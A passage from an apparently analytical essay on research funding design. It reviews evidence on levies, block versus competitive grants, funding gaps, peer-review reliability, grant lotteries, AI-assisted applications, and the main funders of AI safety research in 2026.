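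| A$1 billion industry | Levy | Government money | Total research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing rule, levy at the ceiling | A$5.0m | A$5.0m | A$10.0m |
| Proposed rule, same levy | A$5.0m | A$3.0m | A$8.0m |
| Proposed rule, levy cut to the new ceiling | A$2.5m | A$2.5m | A$5.0m |
| Proposed rule, levy raised to restore the total | A$6.7m | A$3.3m | A$10.0m |

Farmers would have to pay a third more to keep research at its old level. The Commission expected a modest rise in private contributions. In its *Submission on the draft report of the Productivity Commission inquiry* (2010), the federal agriculture department (DAFF) saw no evidence for that and feared that farmers would vote for lower levies or move money into marketing. Britain's experience with near-market research supports the department's doubts. The Australian Government refused to halve the ceiling.

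The match keeps research income stable only while farming is stable. Where the levy is a percentage of sales, a drought that cuts the value of an industry's output by a fifth also cuts the levy and the ceiling by a fifth, so research income in the example falls from A$10 million to A$8 million. A corporation can soften the fall by drawing on reserves. The department warned that if the government made a cut and later reversed it, lost research capacity would not return quickly.

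### Whether levy payers favour quick results

In its draft report, the Productivity Commission said the corporations' research was concentrated on short-term, low-risk projects. The department agreed that this could be improved, though it otherwise defended the system. In its final report, the Commission found that the system did not serve broader rural research needs well, but it credited industry involvement with keeping public money out of research of little practical value and speeding up the use of results.

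The bias arises because a farmer who plans to retire in ten years gains little from research that won't be useful for fifteen, and no farmer gains much from research that mainly helps consumers or people downstream. Britain's levy bodies had a similar bias. Thirtle and colleagues found that the research they sponsored was almost always near-market work on a single commodity, and that the meat body spent far more on promotion than on research. Such research can still have high returns. After 1954, productivity in British sugar beet, which has had a research levy since the 1930s, grew about 1% a year faster than in farming as a whole, though one crop's record can't show how much of that came from the levy.

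Others thought the Australian mix was about right. The NSW Department of Primary Industries argued that joint funding produced a better balance between long-term and short-term research than industry and governments would achieve separately. The corporations' council, CRRDC (2010), pointed to many evaluations that found large benefits and rejected the Commission's view that public money had produced only modest amounts of extra research. But farmers might have funded even a project with large benefits anyway. The Productivity Commission's *Submission to the Rural Research and Development Council* (2011) judges public money by whether it produces valuable research that would not otherwise happen, which evaluations of finished projects seldom show.

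The department also cited government economists who thought weaker public investment had probably contributed to slower productivity growth. The Commission replied that the economists' evidence came from broadacre farms, which are large grain and livestock operations, and that growth across the rural sector had been fairly steady for 25 years. It also cited an estimate that foreign research had contributed nearly twice as much to Australian farm productivity as domestic public research. Neither side's evidence isolates the effect of the levy system.

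Levy payers have not always felt in control of how the corporations invested their money. In 2014 the Senate Rural and Regional Affairs and Transport References Committee began an inquiry that covered their opportunities to influence those investments. A board that ignored its levy payers could fund longer projects, but it would risk losing the vote on the next levy.

The Commission proposed separating the two kinds of research. A new corporation, Rural Research Australia, would sponsor work of broad public benefit with government funding alone, while most of the existing corporations would concentrate on their own industries. The department objected that a new body would cost more to run and lose the close contact with farmers that made the system work. It preferred to give more of the public-benefit research to an existing corporation with a general remit. Losing that contact matters less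 for research whose users are mostly outside the industry. It would matter even less for research funded by a levy on AI companies, which would have reason to steer the money away from tests that could delay their products.

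## Natural experiments and matched comparisons in other sciences

Economists studying other sciences have come closer to isolating the effect of a funding rule than the farming histories have. They follow individual scientists and compare those with similar records who were funded on different terms. Much of this work covers American biomedicine, where the National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the dominant public funder and keeps detailed grant records.

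### Hughes investigators and NIH grantees

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute is a private charity that employs biomedical scientists in their own university laboratories. It chooses people instead of projects. In the 1990s a new investigator received a five-year renewable appointment, could change topic freely, and faced a first review that was fairly tolerant of early failure. An investigator who failed a review still got about two years of tapering support. The R01, NIH's standard grant, pays for a stated project for three to five years, and the money stops if reviewers don't renew it.

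*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compares 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards. It gives the most weight to prize winners whose earlier records resembled those of the Hughes scientists, and measures how each group's output changed after the appointments.

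The Hughes scientists published 39% more papers than the comparison group, and 96% more papers that ranked among the most-cited 1%. Each of their papers was therefore about 41% more likely to reach that top 1% (1.96/1.39 ≈ 1.41). They also published more papers that did worse than anything they had published before their appointment, and they moved further from their earlier topics. One would expect more successes and more failures from people taking bigger risks.

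The main threat to this result is selection. Weighting by past publications accounts for differences in the publication record, but the institute's reviewers also saw research plans and unpublished results. If they picked people who would have written 40% more top papers anyway than others with the same record, the effect of the appointment would shrink from 96% to 40%. To explain the whole gap, they would have had to pick people who would have written nearly twice as many. I doubt that any committee is that good, but the design can't rule out that selection explains half the gap. The change of topics doesn't settle the matter either, since a committee looking for bold people would choose those already planning to try something new.

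The prestige of a Hughes appointment could also have inflated the citations. Azoulay, Stuart and Wang tested this in *Matthew: Effect or Fable?* (2014) by counting citations to papers that investigators had published before their appointment. Citations to those papers rose after the appointment, but only slightly and briefly, so prestige probably explains little of the 96%.

The appointments were also generous, and the study measured output per scientist, not per dollar. The institute pays an investigator's salary and much of the laboratory's costs, and investigators can hold NIH grants as well. More recent appointments, announced in 2024, are worth about $11 million each over seven years, or nearly $1.6 million a year, whereas an R01 with NIH's simplified budget pays at most $250,000 a year in direct costs. These sums aren't directly comparable, because they cover different things and many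 NIH scientists hold several grants. But if Hughes scientists had even three times as much money as their peers and produced twice as many top papers, they would have produced fewer top papers per dollar.

The study compares two kinds of competitive funding, so it isn't evidence for formula funding. Hughes investigators win their places in a fierce national competition that selects people, who are then left alone. The other kind of competition selects projects, which are reviewed every few years. For a funder of alignment research, this suggests that a competition between people or teams could support long-horizon work if the appointments were long and the first review lenient.

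### Block and competitive money in Japan

Japanese universities offer a more direct comparison, because their professors receive both kinds of money. Each chair, a unit of one full professor and a few junior colleagues, got a standard research allowance of $25,000 a year, give or take $10,000, without having to compete for it. Anyone who wanted more could apply for a peer-reviewed government grant.

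Wang, Lee and Walsh (2018), in *Funding model and creativity in science*, surveyed Japanese researchers who had published papers between 2001 and 2006 and asked where the money for each project came from. About 27% replied, which left 1,399 projects by university and hospital professors. Three-quarters of these projects counted as competitively funded, meaning that at least a quarter of their money came from outside the institution.

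The novelty measure uses each paper's reference list. A paper that cites two journals rarely cited together is combining knowledge in an unusual way. For every pair of journals, the measure divides the number of times papers cited them together by the number expected by chance. Each paper's score comes from the rarer end of its pairs, so that one odd reference cannot decide it. The scores have a standard deviation of about 2.1 points.

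Competitively funded papers scored 0.35 points higher on average, a modest difference and the opposite of what Wang and colleagues had expected. But there were large differences between groups of researchers. The scores in the table are calculated from the study's estimates. Each pair of rows has its own baseline, with other measured factors held constant.

| Researcher | Block-funded | Competitively funded | Difference |
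|---|---|---|---|
| Associate or full professor | 0 (baseline) | +0.60 | +0.60 |
| Assistant professor | +0.71 | +0.37 | −0.34 |
| Man | 0 (baseline) | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| Woman | +0.28 | −0.27 | −0.55 |
| At one of the seven leading national universities | 0 (baseline) | +0.89 | +0.89 |
| At another university | +0.33 | +0.58 | +0.25 |

Senior researchers' work was more novel when funded by competitive grants, while junior researchers' work was more novel under block funding. The pattern for women seems to match that of junior researchers, but women led only about 70 projects (5%), and the gap between women and men is not statistically significant under stricter definitions of competitive funding. Researchers outside the seven leading universities also did more novel work on competitive funding. The advantage was smaller than at the leading seven, but that difference could be due to chance.

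The answer may flip with seniority partly because of the application process. A panel may trust a well-known professor with a strange idea but want preliminary data and a safe plan from someone it doesn't know. Junior researchers probably know this and submit their safer ideas. The survey didn't cover proposals, so it can't show whether the caution came from the applicants or the panel.

The other reason applies after the award. A junior researcher with one grant needs to deliver what the proposal promised, because the next grant depends on it. A senior one can change the plan or fund a new direction from another source. Wang and colleagues looked for this effect by separating projects that went largely as planned from those that changed course. Among projects that went to plan, competitive funding was associated with a score 0.59 higher for senior researchers and 0.20 lower for junior ones.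 Among projects that changed course, the figures were 0.80 higher and 1.26 lower. So the penalty for junior researchers was larger where a grant could have restricted them after they won it. The 1.26 figure depends on perhaps a hundred junior projects, only some of them on block funding, and Wang and colleagues call the assumptions behind the split "perhaps heroic".

The size of the junior penalty is also uncertain. When competitive funding is defined by the share of money from outside instead of a yes-or-no category, junior researchers score about the same on novelty with either kind of funding, while senior researchers still score higher with competitive money. Under both definitions, competition helped senior researchers' novelty much more than junior researchers'.

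Nobody assigned projects to funding sources at random, and the survey began from published papers, so it misses bold projects that failed and produced nothing. In the chair system, an assistant professor on block money often worked under a full professor who supplied equipment and protection, which may explain part of the apparent effect of block money. However, the results held when Wang and colleagues controlled for project budget, which the Hughes study did not do in the same way.

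Alignment is a young field, and many people with unusual ideas about it have short track records. If the Japanese pattern carries over, a funder that relies only on project competitions will get novel work from established researchers and conventional work from newcomers. Universities and institutes with some money of their own could let newcomers try out their ideas before competing for grants.

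### Comparing whole countries

Governments have mostly moved towards competitive funding. Sandström and Van den Besselaar (2018), in *Funding, evaluation, and the performance of national research systems*, asked whether countries that rely more on project grants get more for their money. Countries count research spending differently, which makes dividing papers by spending unreliable, so the researchers compared changes in papers with changes in spending. If a country's funding rises by 10% and its number of highly cited papers rises by 15%, its efficiency is 1.5. The way a country counts spending has little effect on this measure as long as it stays the same from year to year.

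The study covered 17 countries, in which project grants made up 30% to 60% of public research money. Changes in total funding explained nearly 70% of the differences in highly cited output. Within the remaining 30%, a larger share of project funding was associated with lower efficiency. *Making academics compete for funding does not lead to better science*, the researchers' ScienceNordic article for general readers, gives Britain and Finland as examples of competitive systems with small gains, and the Netherlands and Spain as examples of the reverse. The efficient countries combined high institutional funding with regular expert reviews of universities' past work.

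Sandström and Van den Besselaar report a correlation of 0.58 between universities' managerial autonomy and lower efficiency, but their sample of 17 countries is very small. If the countries are treated as independent observations, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.14 to 0.83, so the relation could be anywhere from trivial to very strong. The researchers describe their conclusions as provisional because the data are poor, and the journal published a correction to the article in 2024.

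Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues (2010) reached nearly the opposite view in *The governance and performance of universities*. They began with a survey of 196 European universities and the Shanghai ranking, which scores universities on measures such as Nobel prizes and highly cited researchers and gives the top one 500 points. A National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *The Governance and Performance of Research Universities* (2009), gives the correlations. Each percentage point of a university's budget that came from competitive grants was associated with a score 6.5 points higher, and each point from core government funds with a score 3.2 points lower.

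On those figures, ten extra points of competitive money would add 65 points to a university's ranking score. That is over half the gap between universities that need government approval for their budgets, which averaged just above 200, and those that don't, which averaged 316. The simplest explanation for such a large effect is that good universities win more grants. Inside Higher Ed quotes Aghion and colleagues calling reverse causality "quite plausible", since governments may also give productive universities more freedom.

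When a US legislator joins an appropriations committee, universities in the legislator's area tend to receive more money for reasons unrelated to their research. Aghion and colleagues used these windfalls to measure the effect of extra spending. It produced more patents and publications where universities had more autonomy and faced more competition. According to the NBER summary, extra spending raised patenting in New Jersey but may have been wasted in Arkansas, New Mexico and Maine.

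This is the strongest design among the cross-national studies, but people often read its result too broadly. Politics decided the size of each state's windfall, but no similar outside factor decided how competitive its universities were, so New Jersey may differ from Arkansas in many other ways that make money useful, such as having a large drug industry. The windfall money was also closer to an earmark than to a competitive grant. The result therefore supports giving money to universities that are used to competing, but it doesn't show that competitive money does more than core money at the same university. More direct support for competitive funding comes from another test in the same study, which found that universities produced more for a given expenditure in periods when US federal grant competitions had higher stakes.

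The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because one measures the level of quality and the other measures the gain from new money. Britain scores well on level and poorly on gain, and Spain does the reverse, perhaps because it is easier to add top papers where there are few. Autonomy also means different things in the two studies. Aghion and colleagues mean freedom from the state over budgets, hiring and pay. Sandström and Van den Besselaar suspect that managers get this freedom and use it to direct the professors. Both groups favour judging universities on past results.

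Later evidence gives little support to either side. *Do funding modes matter?* (Zacharewicz, Pulido Pavón and colleagues, 2023) combined national and university data for 148 universities in 10 countries between 2011 and 2019. Competitive funding had no effect on highly cited papers and no clear effect on the number of papers. I think that at the scale of a whole university, the split between core and competitive money matters less than the total, and that any real effects are in who gets the money and what they feel free to try, which averages over thousands of academics hide.

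### When the money stops for a while

The studies of interrupted grants address funding stability more directly than the farm regressions do. NIH scientists can apply to renew a grant when it ends, but the new money sometimes arrives late. Tham (2020), in *Science, Interrupted*, tracked laboratories' spending over two years around such delays. Interrupted laboratories cut spending by more than 20% in an average month and by over 90% at the lowest point. Over 24 months, a 20% cut adds up to nearly five months of normal spending. Most of the reduction was in pay. Laboratories with other grants cut less.

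In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (2024), Tham, Staudt and colleagues linked university payrolls to US tax and earnings records. They compared career changes among staff of laboratories that depended on a single R01 grant and had a funding gap of more than 30 days with career changes among staff elsewhere. A gap raised the chance that a staff member was not working in the United States by 3 percentage points, or 40%, which implies a rise from about 7.5% to about 10.5%.

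According to *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, an interruption in funding led about three more of every hundred people in a laboratory to drop out of US employment. About half of those three appear to have left the country for good, and their chance of publishing fell by 90%. The delay was administrative and might last only weeks, but most of the people it pushed out were lost to research.

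Delays are not entirely random, which weakens the comparison. Some laboratories wait because Congress is late with a budget, others because reviewers sent the first application back. Staff in the second group might have left anyway if their laboratory was in decline. Following the same people before and after the gap reduces this problem, though a decline that began at the same time as the gap would still look like an effect of the gap.

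Funding cuts have been harder to study because funders usually cut whatever they think is failing. Babina, He and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Cutting the Innovation Engine* by studying large, temporary falls in federal funding for narrow fields, which hit every researcher in them. Using grant records from 22 US universities, they found that affected researchers published less and founded fewer high-technology companies, and that the lost papers tended to be the better and more basic ones. The researchers also patented more, but the extra patents were of lower quality and more often belonged to private firms, which had replaced part of the lost federal money.

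That finding matters more for AI safety than the loss of papers does. Frontier labs have plenty of money and a direct interest in the subject. If public or charitable funding for an outside safety group fell sharply, a lab would be the most likely new funder, and the research might continue, but with the lab deciding what to publish. The change might not show up in a count of safety papers.

### The American cuts since 2025

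In 2025 the US government terminated or delayed grants on a scale that none of these studies covered. *US Brain Drain Threatens Scientific and Biopharmaceutical Leadership* (2025), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that argues for more federal research spending, reports 12,588 new NIH grants that year, 22% below the 2015 to 2024 average of 16,099. R01 awards fell by 24%, or 1,319 grants. NIH also funded fewer early-career researchers than in any similar period since 2016.

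The fall in the number of NIH awards overstates the fall in funding. In 2025 NIH began paying more of its new grants in full at the start instead of year by year. A five-year grant of $500,000 a year takes $500,000 from the first year's budget under the old method and $2.5 million under the new one, so the same budget starts a fifth as many grants. Each winner is protected against later cuts, but four other applicants get nothing that year. More money is available for new grants in later years because the agency has no instalments left to pay on the earlier ones, but a young scientist rejected in the first year may have left research by then.

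Early reports on laboratories are alarming but rough. *Science & Technology Funding Uncertainty Impacts Regular People, Too*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), cites a survey by the medical news outlet STAT, which found that 23% of NIH-funded laboratories had laid off staff and withdrawn offers to graduate students. FAS used the figure to argue for releasing held-up money, and laboratories in trouble may have been more likely to respond. Self-selection is a greater problem in Scientific American's *U.S. Budget Cuts Are Robbing Early-Career Scientists of Their Future*, because the magazine found interviewees through a call on Reddit. The interviews do agree with Tham's result that other grants provide a cushion. Senior researchers often have several sources of money, while early-career researchers may have only one.

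None of this yet measures lost research, because the papers these laboratories would have written were due over several years and a comparison group is hard to find when the whole country is affected. I expect the harm to careers to exceed what the studies of funding gaps would predict. Technicians and postdocs from an interrupted laboratory can ordinarily look for work in a nearby one, but in 2025 nearby laboratories were often cutting too.

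### Duration, amount and certainty

A funder with a fixed budget has to choose between longer, larger and more certain grants. The studies seldom show which matters most, because length, size and certainty tend to change together.

| Comparison | Duration | Amount | Certainty | What else differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes appointment against NIH grants | Longer | Probably much larger | Higher, with a tapered exit | Prestige, freedom to change topic |
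| Japanese block money against grants | Continuing, against a fixed term | Smaller, allowed for in one check | Higher | No panel to persuade |
| Gap in a renewed NIH grant against no gap | Nearly the same | Slightly smaller | Lower | Possibly a weaker application |
| Fall in federal money for a field | Varies | Smaller | Lower | Company money replaces part of it |

People usually cite the Hughes study as evidence for long grants, but the extra money alone could explain its results. So could the possibility that the scientists liked being free to change their minds. To separate these effects, a funder would have to give similar people the same yearly sum for different lengths of time.

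The studies of funding gaps come closest to isolating the effect of funding certainty. The scientist, project and grant length stay much the same, and the money lost is small compared with the grant, yet staff still leave. This is good evidence that a short break in funding does harm out of proportion to the money withheld, at least in laboratories with one source of income. Nonprofit evaluation groups have little core funding and are similarly exposed.

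Tham's result on other grants suggests that a funder can make a group's income somewhat more certain without lengthening its grants. Suppose a group has one four-year grant with a 50% chance of renewal. Every fourth year, it risks losing all its income. If it instead has two grants of half the size that end two years apart, a refusal removes only half its income, and it has two years to find other funding before the second grant ends. The total funding and the length of each grant stay the same. However, the group would have to apply twice as often, and two grants from the same funder wouldn't protect it if that funder decided to stop supporting the field.

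## Surveys and trials of how grants are applied for and judged

Whether staggered grants are worth the extra applications depends on how long an application takes and how well reviewers judge it. Researchers have measured both, mostly in health research.

### The time it takes to apply

*Making time for science* (Barham, Foltz and Prager, 2014) uses surveys of agricultural and life scientists at leading US research universities from 1975 to 2005. Over that period, their research time fell by about 20% and their administrative time doubled. Applying for grants, managing them and other administration explain most of the fall in research time, while teaching explains little of it.

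The same three economists found in *Making Time for Agricultural and Life Science Research* (2015) that land-grant faculty produced more per hour of research after 1980, especially outside the top ten universities. According to UW–Madison (2014), where two of them worked, they concluded that administration and the search for competitive grants had "swallowed" much of the gain. Formula funds lost value over the same decades, which is consistent with faculty spending more time seeking grants. But other administrative work also grew, and the surveys can't show how much of the lost research time came from the shift to grants.

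Herbert, Barnett and colleagues (2013), in *On the time spent preparing grant proposals*, surveyed researchers who had applied to Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council in March 2012. A new proposal took the team 38 working days and a resubmitted one took 28. The survey's estimate for all 3,727 proposals was about 550 working years, worth A$66 million in salaries, or 14% of the money on offer. The council funded 731 proposals, so applicants spent about 173 working days per award.

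*The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review* (Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) surveyed applicants, reviewers and panel members at two UK research councils. An application cost £24,445 on average, about 3% of the sum requested. With a success rate of 23%, the competitions cost the equivalent of 13% of the money awarded, and applicants bore 89% of that. In the Australian figures, an application also cost about 3% of an average award, so the 3% in the earlier examples was realistic.

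Both surveys rely on volunteers and their memories. Only 11% of the people Pollitt and colleagues approached replied. The Australian sample had only 285 researchers, though their success rate matched the national rate.

Pollitt and colleagues also cite figures for the Research Excellence Framework, the periodic review of past research that helps to set British universities' core funding. It cost 2.4% of the money allocated in 2014 and 3% to 4% in 2021, well under a third of the cost of the grant competitions. Core funding can therefore involve scrutiny, and judging an institution's past work every six or seven years is much cheaper than judging every project in advance.

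Competition is most wasteful when grants are small. When the Australian Centre for Health Services Innovation tried short proposals, applicants spent only about seven days on each, according to *Streamlined research funding using short proposals and accelerated peer review*. But the centre made just 21 awards, averaging A$57,000, from 228 eligible applications. At the daily salary cost implied by Herbert and colleagues' figures, the applicants' time was worth about 70% of the money awarded.

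Herbert and colleagues found no sign that spending longer on a proposal raised its chance of success. *To Apply or Not to Apply* (von Hippel and von Hippel, 2015) found the same among 195 astronomers and psychologists in the United States, whose proposals took about 171 hours each. Those who wrote more proposals did win more money. Weak teams may need longer to write a proposal, which would hide some of the benefit of extra care, but scientists still have a fairly clear incentive to send more applications.

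It is hard for a funder to reduce the total time applicants spend on proposals. Herbert and colleagues noted that the key scientific information took up nine pages of an 80 to 120 page proposal. Yet *Grant preparation blowout despite simplified NHMRC process* (Medical Xpress, 2015) reports that after the council simplified its form, total time rose from 574 working years in 2012 to 614 in 2014. (Herbert and colleagues had earlier estimated 550 for the 2012 round.) A short first stage may not save much either. If it takes a quarter of the time of a full proposal and eliminates 30% of applicants, the total falls by only 5%, because everyone writes the short version and 70% then also write the full proposal.

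### Whether reviewers agree

The effort spent on grant applications would be easier to justify if reviewers reliably found the best proposals. Researchers cannot watch real NIH panels, so for *'Your comments are meaner than your score'*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) recruited 42 experienced reviewers, formed four panels and gave them 25 real cancer research applications with the names changed. As at NIH, three reviewers scored each application in advance, the panel discussed the better half, and every member then voted. Final scores run from 10 (best) to 90 (worst).

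One application, under the pseudonym Abel, scored 20 in one panel, 29 in another and 50 in a third, where lower scores are better. The fourth panel ranked it too low to discuss. If the funder supported every application that scored 30 or better, Abel's laboratory would get the grant only if the application went to one of the first two panels. Otherwise, it might have to lay people off.

All four panels reviewed 14 of the applications. With a cut-off of 30, all four would have refused the same nine, and at least one panel would have accepted each of the other five.

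| Application | Panel 1 | Panel 2 | Panel 3 | Panel 4 | Panels that would fund it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abel | 20.0 | 29.1 | 50.0 | not discussed | 2 |
| Washington | 39.0 | 35.0 | not discussed | 26.3 | 1 |
| Foster | 42.0 | 38.2 | 29.2 | 45.0 | 1 |
| Zhang | not discussed | not discussed | 29.2 | not discussed | 1 |
| Adamsson | 30.0 | not discussed | not discussed | not discussed | 1 |

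Discussion made members of the same panel agree more, but it made different panels agree less with each other. The transcripts suggest this happened because each panel worked out its own idea of what a 4 meant on the nine-point scale, where 1 is best. In one meeting, three reviewers had settled on a 4 for an application called Molloy. The chair remarked that a 4 was very good for something with such serious problems, and all three moved to 5. That panel's final score was 50, while another panel gave Molloy 30.

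*Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) examined reviewers' first scores and written critiques and found that the outcome depended more on the reviewer than on the research proposed. In UW–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, Elizabeth Pier explains that each reviewer was internally consistent, but reviewers differed in how they turned a given number of weaknesses into a score.

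These two studies probably make peer review look worse than it is, because the applications were all good. NIH had funded 16 of the 25 on the first attempt and the other nine after revision. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* points out that several studies with low agreement used only the top applications, and that a reanalysis covering the full range found better agreement. Reviewers also find poor work easier to spot. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on over 80% of the poorer applications and only about a third of the best. Some of that gap is due to chance, since two people who each reject most applications will often reject the same ones.

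The largest recent study covers real applications of every quality. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed reviews from four Norwegian funders, starting from a set of 134,991. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications. For a single review it was between 0.18 and 0.29. Averaging helps, by a standard formula in which r is the reliability of one review and k the number of reviewers:

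reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

At the Research Council of Norway, agreement between reviewers (r) was 0.23 and each application had about 3.5 reviews, so the reliability of the combined score was about 0.5. To reach 0.75, the usual threshold for "good", the council would need 11 reviewers per application.

If scores follow a bell curve and reliability is one half, two separate panels that each choose 20 winners from the same 100 proposals would share about nine. Two random draws would share four. Herbert and colleagues asked their Australian applicants how many of the 20 ought to match, and the most common answer was 15. That would take a reliability of about 0.9, which would require about 30 Norwegian reviewers per proposal.

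Choosing different reviewers wouldn't do much to increase agreement. Hesselberg and colleagues tested gender, age, expertise and several other factors, and nearly all had small effects. Unexpectedly, the largest effect was that specialists disagreed about 15% more than other reviewers. Some of that disagreement is useful, because specialists notice problems on which informed people differ. As an exception to the general pattern of disagreement, *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU’s Seventh Framework* reports high agreement among the experts who judged a large European fellowship and training programme.

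The evidence supports using panels to reject weak proposals. It gives much less support to using them to make fine distinctions among good ones, which decide who wins when a funder has money for only one good proposal in three or four, as often happens in USDA's competitive programme.

### Attitudes to risk and to longer grants

Funders usually rank proposals by their average score, which works against unusual ideas. Suppose 1 is the best score, and three reviewers give one proposal 3, 3 and 3 and another 1, 1 and 7. Both average 3, so they rank equally, even though two reviewers gave the second the best possible score. *Choose Your Moments*, by Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, reports an experiment in which scientists chose which projects to fund. They typically preferred projects on which reviewers disagreed more. This preference was strongest among those who knew the subject best, and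 it was weaker, though still present, when budgets were tight.

These preferences would have changed the decision on about 10% of projects in earlier studies that imitated NIH review. The true figure may be lower, because it is easier to say you would back a risky project than to spend a real budget on it. Still, the experiment suggests that the averaging rule causes some of the caution that people blame on reviewers. A funder could easily change the rule, for example by setting aside a few awards for proposals that split the panel.

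The evidence that longer grants also encourage risk is weaker than their supporters tend to assume. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, offered US academics hypothetical grants that varied at random in size and length, and asked how each would change their research. Longer grants increased willingness to take risks only among academics who already had tenure (a permanent job). Longer and larger grants both made researchers less concerned with speed. All of these effects were small.

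The researchers were also very unwilling to accept less money in exchange for a longer grant. This may be because spreading the same total over more years pays for fewer people each year. Myers and Tham conclude that a grant's design matters more through its effect on who applies than through its effect on what the winners do. This adds to the doubt about how much of the Hughes investigators' success is due to their long appointments.

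The survey's result on tenure matters most for safety research. Staff at a nonprofit evaluator have no tenure, so a five-year project grant may not make them bolder if they expect to be looking for work in the sixth year. Core funding that would keep them employed after a failed project might have that effect. But the survey covered only academics, and people whose salary depends on the grant would probably value extra years more than professors do.

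### Lotteries among fundable proposals

If panels can reject weak proposals but can't rank good ones, a funder could stop ranking and draw lots among those that pass. The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences in the UK, has done this since 2022 for grants of up to £10,000. Its fellows check each application against a quality threshold, and the roughly 60% that pass go into the draw.

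The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports results from the trial's first three years and its extension to 2028. Applications rose by about 70%. Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage went from 13% of applicants to 19%, and from 11% of award holders to 17%. Their share of awards is still two points below their share of applications. Awards are drawn at random from the applications that pass a quality check, so the gap must come from the check or from chance.

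The lottery may not have caused all of the rise in applications. Thomas, Barnett and Emond's conference paper on how the trial affected who applies compares the years before and after the switch, but ChatGPT came out the year the trial began, and a chatbot makes a small application much easier to write.

With 70% more applicants, total writing time falls only if each application takes at least 41% less effort than before. The Academy's fellows must check every extra application, but they no longer spend hours at the end on what Ken Emond, its head of research awards, called "very fine distinctions". Schulz (2024) reports that Emond told a webinar for other funders and researchers that feedback had become easier too, because the Academy can tell people whether they failed the quality check or were simply unlucky. The Academy's chief executive reported greater acceptance among rejected applicants,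 according to Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025).

A lottery may also change which research gets funded. The Research on Research Institute's *Funding high-risk research* found that adding a random element weakened the link between winning a grant and an applicant's past citations, and strengthened the link between winning and novel and interdisciplinary work.

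Lotteries also make it possible to measure what a grant achieves, because winners and losers differ only by luck. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has drawn lots among shortlisted applicants since 2013. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, followed 88 of these applicants for nearly four years on average. Winners published 5% fewer papers than losers and had 6% more citations. The estimate for papers is too imprecise to show whether funding affected output, since its 95% interval runs from 33% fewer to 39% more. Some losers may also have found money elsewhere, and four years is short for health research.

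Schulz lists similar lotteries at the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany and the Austrian Science Fund, while the Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots only to break ties. Most of these grants are small or exploratory. A lottery would suit seed money for new people in AI safety, but it would be a poor way to provide an institute's main income, since staff would leave after an unlucky draw as they do after any other funding gap.

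### Applications written with AI

In 2025 NIH reported that some scientists were submitting large numbers of applications, some possibly written with AI tools, and that such tools had let individuals submit more than 40. It responded by limiting each principal investigator, the scientist in charge of a project, to six applications a year. According to University of Maryland, Baltimore's *NOT-OD-25-132*, the limit covers renewals and resubmissions as well as new proposals, but not training or conference grants. Ohio State University reports that the rule took effect on 25 September 2025, and that NIH does not treat an application substantially developed by AI as the applicant's original work.

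NIH's cap of six applications per scientist a year stops the extreme cases but does little about a general increase, because NIH says that relatively few scientists averaged more than six. If the typical applicant goes from two applications to four, reviewers have twice the work and nobody has exceeded the cap. The cap also limits how far a laboratory can improve its odds by applying more often. If each application has a 10% chance of success, six give a 47% chance of at least one grant and twelve would give 72%.

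There is still little evidence on whether AI helps applicants. *The AI Grant Writing Paradox* (Griffin, 2026) describes a study, covered by *Nature* in February 2026, in which NIH proposals written with AI help won more often but scored lower on novelty and looked more like projects that NIH had already funded. Griffin's account is second-hand and was written for a company in the grant-writing business. The finding is also a correlation, and teams that adopt AI early may differ from others in ways that help them win. But the pattern is plausible, since a model that has learned from existing text will tend to suggest what past winners wrote.

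When proposals become easier to write, reviewers have more to read, but the more serious problem is that a good proposal becomes weaker evidence of a good idea. As in Gross and Bergstrom's model, it is evidence only because a strong team finds it easier to write. Suppose the chance of a grant is worth 25 days of work to either of two teams, and a convincing proposal takes the strong team 10 days and the weak team 40. Only the strong team applies, so the panel learns something just from receiving a proposal. If AI cuts both times by nine-tenths, to one day and four days, both teams apply with convincing proposals. The panel then has twice as many proposals to read and learns less from each. Reviewers who already struggled to rank good proposals now also have to distinguish them from many that only look good.

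AI could also shift the cost of grant applications from applicants to reviewers. In Pollitt and colleagues' figures, applicants spent about £21,700 on each application, and reviewers and panel members about £2,700. If AI cut the applicants' cost by 90%, funders could receive about five times as many applications before the total cost exceeded today's. Reviewers would then have five times as much work, and they are a small group of busy people whom funders mostly can't replace.

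Funders can instead judge applicants on things that are harder to generate than a proposal, such as past results, working code or an interview. That would favour people with a record, and the Japanese survey suggested that project competitions may already make newcomers cautious. Many of the most promising applicants in AI safety are newcomers, and nearly all of them will be skilled at using the tools that make proposals easy to write.

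## Who funds AI safety research in 2026 and on what terms

Funding depends less on written proposals in AI safety than in health research. One private funder supplies most of the money and finds most of its grantees through its own enquiries. Open competitions are small and hard to win. Some charities give organisations general support, and others practise regranting, passing a budget to individuals or groups who choose the grantees.

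### The main funders

The fullest public list of funders is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund, which runs a platform where people post funding proposals publicly, last updated the list on 1 November. The list's figures are below, in millions of dollars.

| Funder | What it is | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Formerly Open Philanthropy. Its main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna | 409 | 1,000 |
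| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to wealthy donors | 60 | 200 |
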